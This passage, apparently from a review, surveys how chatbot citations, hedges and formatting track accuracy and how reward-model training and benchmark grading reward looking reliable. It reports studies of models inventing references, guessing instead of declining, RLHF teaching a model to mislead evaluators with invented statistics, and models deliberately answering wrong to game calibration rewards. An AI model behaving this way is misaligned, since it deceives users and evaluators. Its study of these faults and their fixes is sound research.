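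In a test somewhat closer to normal use, Zhao and colleagues asked four models for a paragraph with references on each of 144 questions, without web search. Even under the most favourable of five sets of instructions, they could confirm that no more than 47.5% of any model's references existed. When they asked for papers from a limited range of years, usually recent ones, the confirmed share fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. The references still looked right, and at most 2.6% of them fell outside the requested years, even though the models had invented many of them.

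Zhao and colleagues' program left between 36% and 61% of references unresolved, depending on the model and instructions. When they checked 35 of the unresolved references by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained uncertain.

Chatbots that search the web mostly cite pages that exist, but those pages may not support the answer. Seo and colleagues collected answers from ten search-based models made by five companies and compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. They judged that 30.6% of the citations distorted their source. In most of these cases, the claim was missing from the page rather than slightly exaggerated. They also judged that 27.1% of citations were to a type of source unsuited to the subject, as a personal blog would be for a medical question.

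The models that chose the most respectable sources did not represent them the most faithfully. Only 8% of GPT-5's sources were unsuitable, but 42% of its citations distorted the cited page. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30% and 12%. A reader who looked only at the web addresses would probably have trusted GPT-5's citations more, although they were much less likely to support the text.

Seo and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they could download only 58% of the pages, and the missing pages were disproportionately forums. That argument works for unsuitable sources but is less convincing for distorted ones, because a page that loads only partly for a program may seem to lack a claim that a human visitor would find there.

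They also report the share of users who would encounter at least one misleading citation, with a maximum of 96% in the abstract and 90% in the main text. Such figures depend heavily on the number of citations. If each citation independently had a 30.6% chance of distorting its source, an answer with seven citations would contain at least one that did so 92% of the time, compared with 30.6% for an answer with one citation of the same quality.

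### A test with both hedges and links

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University recorded hedges, links and accuracy in the same test. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, March 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

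The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times, and it never declined to answer. The article doesn't report how many of the 15 hedged answers were wrong. If all of them were, the hedge would have been a valid cue, because up to 36% of the unhedged answers were right and none of the hedged ones were. Even then, 119 of the 134 errors would have had no hedge. If the hedges were spread evenly across right and wrong answers, about ten would have fallen on wrong ones and the cue would have had no validity.

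The links often couldn't be used to check the answers. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited addresses that led to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones, but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. The tests were run in February 2025, once per excerpt, on an unusual task, so the error rates are weak evidence about today's tools. The method is still a good template for an audit, because the right answer was known for every query and anyone could check the links.

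### Formatting habits

Formatting seems to depend heavily on which company made the chatbot. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced every word in chatbot answers with a placeholder, keeping only formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. A program trained on the results could tell with 73% accuracy which of five chatbots had written an answer, where chance was 20%. Claude, for example, used bold type and headings less often than the others.

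These habits appear to come mostly from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. On four models without that training, the same method was right 38.5% of the time, where chance would give 25%. On the chatbot versions of four models from the same families, it was right 78% of the time.

Sun and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and their chatbots date from 2024, but their results still matter for designing an audit. Each model needs its own audit. If an auditor pools answers from several chatbots, and the one that uses the most headings also happens to be the most accurate, headings will look like a valid cue even if they don't predict accuracy within any single chatbot.

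### Guessing instead of declining

A model that doesn't know an answer can decline to give one, which is a clearer signal than any hedge. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November by Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions at its maximum effort setting.

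In September, Artificial Analysis reported 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 51% to 59% between the two Astra models may not mean that the newer one guesses more, because Artificial Analysis removed some questions that had become too easy and added new ones in October.

The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer. The share of its answers that are wrong also depends on how much it knows. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses wrong on 59% of the other 40, so it gives about 24 wrong answers, declines about 16 times, and is right about 72% of the time when it answers. The second guesses wrong on 4%, so it gives fewer than two wrong answers and is right about 97% of the time when it answers. An unhedged answer from the second model therefore deserves far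 more trust, even though both models know the same amount.

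## Removing the training pressure that rewards looking reliable

Chatbots rarely hedge and often guess when they don't know, partly because of how developers train them. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further on people's choices between answers and on questions with automatic grading. Both kinds of training can reward an answer for looking reliable whether or not it is. Most studies of this problem date from 2024 and 2025, so they are better evidence of how these habits arise than of how strong they are in today's chatbots.

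### How a small preference becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. They can't check every claim. A rater who doesn't look up the depth of Lake Baikal will probably pick the answer with the exact figure and the link, because it seems better supported. Developers then train a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict the raters' choices. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well.

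The usual formula for the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a rater picks answer $A$ over answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\bigl(r(A)-r(B)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose an answer's score is its quality $q$ plus a constant bonus $b$ if it has a link. Between two equally good answers, the one with the link wins with probability $\sigma(b)$. If $b$ is 0.4, that is 60%, a fairly mild preference.

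The chatbot's training can turn this mild preference into a near-universal habit. Developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, with the size of the penalty set by a constant $\beta$. At the optimum, training has multiplied the odds that an answer has a link by $e^{b/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the bonus $b$ of 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 55.

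The bonus is the same for right and wrong answers, because raters gave it without checking. Suppose that, whatever the question, the chatbot originally added links to 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. After training, the shares would be about 99% and 96%. For a reader who judged answers only by their links, the AUC would fall from 0.65 to 0.51. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction.

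### What raters vote for

*Relying on the Unreliable*, the source of the trivia experiment on hedges, also examined four datasets in which raters chose between texts. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters favoured plain statements over both. But people in the trivia experiment relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so a chatbot can sound sure just by dropping its hedges.

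Raters also tend to choose longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. The gap was wider in a benchmark judged by GPT-4, where winning answers averaged 325 words and losing ones 239.

The best evidence on citations comes from a version of the site for chatbots that search the web. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes there between March and May 2025 and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula with extra terms for features of the answers. Longer answers tended to win (a coefficient of 0.334), and so did answers with more citations (0.209). If two answers were otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in citations on the researchers' normalised scale would raise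 the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

In about 800 of the conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones.

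The paper acknowledges that its analysis is correlational, and more thorough answers may contain more citations, both supporting and irrelevant. People also voted for the answer they preferred, which isn't always the one they thought more accurate. But whatever the voters' reasons, a reward model trained on their votes could easily score an irrelevant citation about as highly as a supporting one.

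### What reward models learn

Reward models can exaggerate the preferences in their training data. In the datasets that *Relying on the Unreliable* examined, hedged texts won only about 9% less often than plain ones. Yet when an open reward model trained on those datasets scored answers to questions about capital cities, plain answers averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged answers means that the plain answer would win 99.7% of the time. The comparison is rough because the datasets covered many other kinds of text, but the difference is very large.

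Numerical confidence has a similar effect. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to existing answers, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy of the same answer, even when raters had originally rejected that answer. Standard training with reward models generally made chatbots more accurate, but their stated confidence matched their accuracy less closely (higher ECE) and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (lower AUC).

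For formatting, Zhang and colleagues built 200 pairs of answers per feature. They took an answer that had the feature and removed it to make the other version. An unbiased judge should favour each version about half the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting ties as half:

| Judge | Bold type | List | Link | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
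| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 75.0 | 97.3 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 15.0 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 28.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 27.0 | 55.0 |

All five judges favoured bold type, but they differed on links and emojis. Training against ArmoRM would tend to remove links, and training against Skywork-Critic to add them. Such differences may be one reason formatting varies so much between companies' chatbots.

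Very little data is enough to bias a reward model towards a format. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with lists from a set of comparisons, and a reward model trained on the rest favoured lists in 51% of pairs. When they added comparisons in which the answer with a list always won, making up just 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

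The team next trained chatbots with several of these reward models. In one experiment, every chatbot used more bold type and lists than the model it started from, including the one whose reward model was trained on data with neither feature. The increase was largest under methods that generate and score new answers throughout training. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

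*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people. GPT-4o rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models scored the list-like version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. People liked the lists too, so the models' choices seldom differed from the human majority's. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

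The result for jargon resembles the one for hedges. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters picked the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. The reward models seem to have turned this slight preference into a strong one, which the judges of the rewritten answers did not share. But most of those judges had to justify their choices in writing, so they may have been more careful than ordinary raters.

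Training sometimes rewards vagueness over exact detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues define a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They suggest that raters may penalise broad claims less because such claims are harder to prove false. A reward model can therefore favour an answer that seems to cover everything over one that gives a specific figure.

### How training can make errors more convincing

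A chatbot trained to score well with a reward model might still fail to mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that solved programming problems. For the reading questions, 35 people each had three minutes to decide which of two options was correct, using the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

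The researchers used two reward models for the reading questions, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in answers approved (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
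|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Assuming it stayed constant, the figures for approval and evaluators' errors imply that the share of all answers that were wrong but approved rose by 8 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were right and approved changed by between −5 and +1. Nearly all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers.

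Wen and colleagues found that before the training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, or invented evidence that was obviously irrelevant. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The training had removed contradictions that can warn readers of a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources, readers were less likely to accept wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves.

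When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore came mostly from the gap between what looked right to evaluators and what was right. The models had 7 billion parameters and the evaluators had little time, so the effect may differ in size for current chatbots or for people with more time to check.

### Right-or-wrong grading

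Developers also train and compare models on questions with known answers, usually scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess scores $p$ on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give some, but may still score it below an answer with invented facts.

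Right-or-wrong grading creates a different pressure from the one raters create. It mainly discourages a model from declining to answer, because graders will often accept a hedged answer if it contains the right figure. It can also encourage exactness, because only an exact date can earn the point when the grader requires a specific day. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about a date by bluffing with "September 30" instead of saying "sometime in autumn".

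They propose charging for wrong answers and telling the model the price. Each question would instruct the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering is then worthwhile only if

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which holds exactly when } p>t$$

A threshold of 0.5 implies a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 a penalty of 3 and 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

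Penalizing errors can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI reports results on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, for two of its older models. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by 2 percentage points. Subtracting 1 point per error gives o4-mini −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. These scores don't show how the models would do if they were told about the penalty, since both might then decline more often.

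Kalai and colleagues insist on stating the threshold because otherwise no single model can be best for everyone. The more harm errors do, the more cautious the best model is. They also want the penalty in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. They think a separate test for invented answers will have little influence while most other tests reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues base their case on a proof and a survey of benchmarks, not on training experiments. The proof is sound, but it does not establish how much of a chatbot's guessing comes from developers' pursuit of benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues also show that even a model trained on error-free text should make some errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model without further training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. New grading that penalizes errors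 can encourage a model to decline such questions, but it can't supply the missing knowledge.

### Separating style from content in public rankings

Developers advertise their places in rankings based on people's votes, so a ranking that rewards length or formatting gives them a reason to train for it. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, changed how the site calculates its scores. They added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

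$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Bigl(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Bigr)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two chatbots, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers in a feature such as length or the number of headings, and $\gamma_k$ is how strongly that feature sways votes. The regression estimates the $\theta$ and $\gamma$ values together. Ranking the chatbots by $\theta$ alone then predicts which would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

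The adjustment changed the ranking, and length mattered more than formatting. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later adjusted for emojis and emotional tone as well. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking, launched by September 2025, that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

The method can adjust only for features that someone has thought to count, and those listed for these rankings do not include hedges or exact figures. The method can also remove credit that an answer deserves. If hard questions need long answers, length is correlated with quality, and the regression may attribute part of the quality to style. Arena, the company that now runs the site, acknowledges the same problem with tone, since a positive tone and a good answer may go together.

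### Correcting the reward model

Adjusting a ranking doesn't change the votes, so a reward model trained on them will still learn their bias. The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from an answer's score for every word. It works if that amount equals the bonus raters give length for its own sake, but the bonus probably depends on the question. In Miroyan and colleagues' data, length had less than half as much influence on votes for simple factual questions as on votes overall (0.156 against 0.334). A penalty set for the average question would then be too large for factual ones, and the chatbot might drop its hedges to save words.

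Deleting the biased examples from the training data can greatly shrink the dataset and weaken the reward model. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair in which either answer had bold type or lists, they lost 57% of their data. The reward model became neutral on both features, but its scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell by 4 to 8 points in each category.

They had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, which together predict the raters' choices. Training pushes one score to follow the amount of formatting and the other to be unrelated to it, and developers then discard the formatting score. This correction reduced how often the reward model favoured bold type from 89% of pairs to 50.5%, and lists from 92.5% to 53%. RewardBench scores stayed about the same or improved. When Zhang and colleagues used a corrected reward model to rank eight chatbots,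 Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first and one of the Llama models fell from second to fifth.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used paired examples instead. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original winner as the winner. Further training on these pairs cut the reward models' average disagreement with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, without lowering their RewardBench scores:

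| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The training overcorrected for flattery and lists. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so there was no excess preference to remove. Such overcorrection is likely because the added feature is always in the losing answer of a pair. A reward model can learn that the feature is bad, when the aim was to teach it that the feature doesn't matter. Adding the feature to the winning answer equally often would avoid this.

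Correcting some biases can also leave others in place or make them worse. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several biases, but not those for formatting. After retraining, the model's preference for bold type fell from 95.5% of pairs to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

The two teams also disagree about the goal. Zhang and colleagues want the reward model to favor each format 50% of the time when two answers differ only in formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues want it to match people's preferences, so if people prefer lists, the reward model should too. Matching people makes sense for features that make answers easier to read, but not for features that people mistake for evidence of accuracy, because the reward model would learn the same mistake. Votes alone don't show which of these reasons explains a preference.

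Both teams measured the reward models' choices, so their results don't show how much a corrected reward model would change a chatbot's answers or whether readers would judge those answers more accurately.

### Why a neutral reward doesn't make a cue informative

If the bonus $b$ for a link is zero, training no longer favours links, but it doesn't favour putting them on right answers either. The chatbot that originally linked 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones would keep those shares, and a reader who went by links alone would still have an AUC of 0.65. A chatbot that started with links on half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones would stay at an AUC of 0.5 and continue to mislead readers who trust linked answers more.

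Zhang and colleagues' test compares two versions of the same answer, one with a feature such as a link and one without. The ideal result is that the reward model scores the version with the feature higher 50% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. A reward model could therefore pass the test perfectly and still teach a chatbot nothing about when to use a link.

For a cue to become more informative, its reward has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Leng and colleagues' retrained reward model, for example, favours high stated confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. A constant penalty, which is a negative $b$, would instead make links rare in right and wrong answers alike and remove sources that some readers would have opened.

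## Training the wording to rise and fall with reliability

Training can make hedges informative only if it rewards them on answers that are likely to be wrong and discourages them on answers that are likely to be right. Steyvers and colleagues made hedges informative without training, by choosing each answer's opening phrase according to the model's intrinsic confidence. Researchers have since tried to train models to do this by scoring the probability a model states, rewarding the effect of its wording on a simulated reader, or rewarding the model for stating its intrinsic confidence. Another method rewrites finished answers without changing the model.

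Most of these experiments used open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's leading chatbots, so their results are better evidence of which rewards work than of how well a current chatbot would do after the same training.

### Scoring the stated probability

Suppose a chatbot ends its answer about Lake Baikal with a probability $q$ that the answer is right. The Brier penalty is the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the chatbot has a 60% chance of being right and states 0.60, the penalty is 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, or 0.24 on average. If it states 0.95, the penalty is almost zero when it is right but about 0.90 when it is wrong, or 0.36 on average. Understating its chances also raises the average penalty, to 0.33 if it states 0.30.

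For any true probability $p$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated probability, and the second is zero only when $q=p$. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking penalties lack it. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of the squared one, it would average 0.48 for stating 0.60 and only 0.40 for stating 1.00, so training would push the chatbot to exaggerate its confidence.

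The Brier penalty alone has a serious flaw. A chatbot that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a probability of 0 loses nothing, while one that makes an honest attempt with a 60% chance loses 0.24. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a right answer. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A model that states its true chance of being right then earns, on average,

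$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and being candid about it.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. It reasoned, answered, wrote a short analysis of its own uncertainty and then stated a probability. They compared it with a model that they rewarded only for correct answers, and also with a version of that model whose confidence came from a second model trained to spot its errors:

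| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUC | Six other question sets: accuracy, ECE, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model | 63.0%, 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9%, 0.24, 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

The expected calibration error of the model trained only on correctness equals its error rate on both the familiar and the unfamiliar questions, which is what happens when a model's stated confidence is always near 100%. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point.

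The reward mattered much more than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a probability, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even without the analysis. But on the same questions, the average probability that the correctness-only model assigned to the words of its answer had an AUC of 0.72, slightly higher than RLCR's 0.69. So on familiar questions, RLCR may mostly have taught the model to report a signal it already had.

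Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, using the same reward written in a different form. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model stated a confidence above 0.7 on 88.6% of its wrong answers before training and on 3.9% afterwards. Lowering its confidence on every answer would have produced much of this improvement, because the model was wrong nearly two thirds of the time. But Guo and colleagues report that the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also grew.

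Another model was trained to write a warning marker in its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and scored 0 with it. Including the marker therefore gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%. The trained model put it on 59% of its wrong answers, up from 38%.

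### When the reward teaches a model to give up

If the penalty for bad confidence is too large relative to the point for correctness, a model can score higher by deliberately answering wrong. With a Brier penalty of weight $k$, a model that candidly reports its probability $p$ of being correct scores $p-kp(1-p)$ on average. If $k$ is 2, this equals $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. On such hard questions, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which scores 0. This incentive disappears only when $k$ is 1 or less.

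Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models exploit this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed:

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
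| Correctness and Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic penalty did more damage because it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, so giving up is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

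Models don't always learn the exploit. With the doubled penalty, accuracy hardly changed on one set of maths problems but fell to almost zero on a harder set. A developer who tested the reward only on the first set would have missed the exploit, so it is safer to choose a reward that cheating can't increase.

Some rewards punish overstated confidence more than understated confidence, even though stating the true chance of being right still gives the highest expected reward. One reward in Tan and colleagues' comparison gives $c$ for a right answer with stated confidence $c$ and $c+\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. If the true chance is 60%, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077 compared with stating 60%, and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. Under the Brier penalty, either would lower it by 0.04. Models trained with rewards that punish overstatement more were generally less overconfident,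 which might suit a medical chatbot. But on the harder maths problems, this reward cut accuracy on the easy questions from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it gave the model no reason to answer wrongly.

### Confidence that stays bunched at the top

Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that before any such training, three models stated a confidence below 0.5 on fewer than 5% of their answers. They prove that training pushes a model towards or away from a given confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it. A model that almost never states 30% confidence therefore gets almost no training in stating it.

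As a result, the stated confidence of an RLCR-trained model stayed bunched at a few high values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower, so a reader would have had little warning that its answers on the hard test were so much less accurate.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence, which is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. They then pick equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the training covers the whole range. They train the model on the reasoning from right answers only, but on the target confidence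 from all the examples.

With this preparation, RLCR's ECE on maths fell from 0.14 to 0.09 and its AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. The preparation also helped the four other calibration methods tested. When the model had to output its confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a percentage, the AUC after preparation was 0.80. Three words separate answers less finely than a hundred percentages, and ordinary hedges may lose information in the same way.

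### Rewarding the effect on a simulated reader

A stated probability at the end of an answer covers one claim, but a paragraph may contain ten. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, reward a model for what a reader concludes from the whole text. They turn a trivia question with a known answer into a writing request, such as a request for a paragraph on the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. A simulated reader sees the paragraph, then the original question, and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability this reader gives to the correct answer, *Treasure Island*.

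Suppose the model thinks *Treasure Island* has a 60% chance and another book 40%. If its paragraph leads the reader to those same probabilities, the average reward is

$$0.6\ln 0.6+0.4\ln 0.4\approx-0.67$$

If the paragraph leaves the reader 95% sure of *Treasure Island*, the average score falls to −1.23, because the reader is confident and wrong 40% of the time. Unlike in Tan and colleagues' experiments, the logarithm gives the model no incentive to give up here. The score depends on the probability the reader gives to the true answer, so a deliberately useless paragraph scores poorly.

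The base model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, rarely expressed doubt, so Band and colleagues first had to train it to do so. They sampled several paragraphs on each topic and had Claude 2 merge them into one summary, with confidence statements that reflected how many of the samples contained each claim. They trained the model on these summaries, then applied reinforcement learning with the simulated reader.

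They then gave the paragraphs to people and told them to ignore what they already knew. For paragraphs from a model trained only to be correct, readers' top answers were right 59.6% of the time and their ECE was 0.404, which again equals the error rate. These readers evidently believed nearly everything they read. ECE fell to 0.163 with the summaries alone and to 0.116 with the full method, while accuracy stayed at about 60%. This strongly suggests that the wording conveyed the model's confidence, although many of the statements were percentages, which are hard to misread. People who are free to use their own knowledge might respond differently.

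Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, also use a simulated reader, but theirs only accepts or rejects each answer. They had a model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model, the listener, judged each reply with the answer itself blanked out, so it had to go on the wording. The researchers then ranked the possible outcomes:

- The best outcomes are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects.
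- A right answer that the listener rejects is worse.
- A wrong answer that the listener accepts is worst.

The researchers used these rankings to build about 14,000 pairs of better and worse replies, then trained three models to favour the better ones. The listener's AUC rose by an average of 20.7 points, and its calibration error fell by 7.8 points. The models hedged more when unsure, sometimes said "I don't know", and used a more authoritative tone and more detail when they were right. Before training, they often added invented backstories to their answers, such as a memory of seeing a film in a cinema.

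The effect carried over to people. On 100 trivia questions, people accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a LACIE-trained model and did not reject significantly more right ones. With so few questions, the test could have missed a moderate rise in rejected right answers. Still, general wariness does not easily explain such a large drop in accepted errors, because it would also have made people accept fewer right answers.

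### Rewarding agreement with intrinsic confidence

RLCR, Band and colleagues' method and LACIE all reward confidence that matches whether the answer is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on faithful calibration, which means matching the confidence a model expresses to its intrinsic confidence. Its method, RLMF, has the model write a confidence score after every sentence. The main reward depends on how closely each score matches the model's intrinsic confidence in that sentence, estimated from agreement among sampled answers. Smaller rewards for accuracy, factual calibration and correct formatting keep the model from sacrificing accuracy for faithfulness.

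The new element is a test of self-knowledge. After each answer, the model predicts what share of its confidence scores were faithful. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the actual share, the quality of the self-judgement is

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When an answer is more faithful than the average of the answers sampled for that question, RLMF multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by $1+Z$. Suppose four of five sentences have faithful scores, so the actual share is 0.8. A prediction of 0.7 gives a multiplier of 1.99, and a prediction of 0.2 gives 1.64. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, however accurate the prediction.

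Even the poor prediction in this example gets a multiplier well above 1. RLMF therefore increases the overall weight on faithfulness as well as rewarding self-knowledge. Comparing RLMF with standard reinforcement learning isolates the value of self-knowledge only if the standard version gives faithfulness a similar extra weight.

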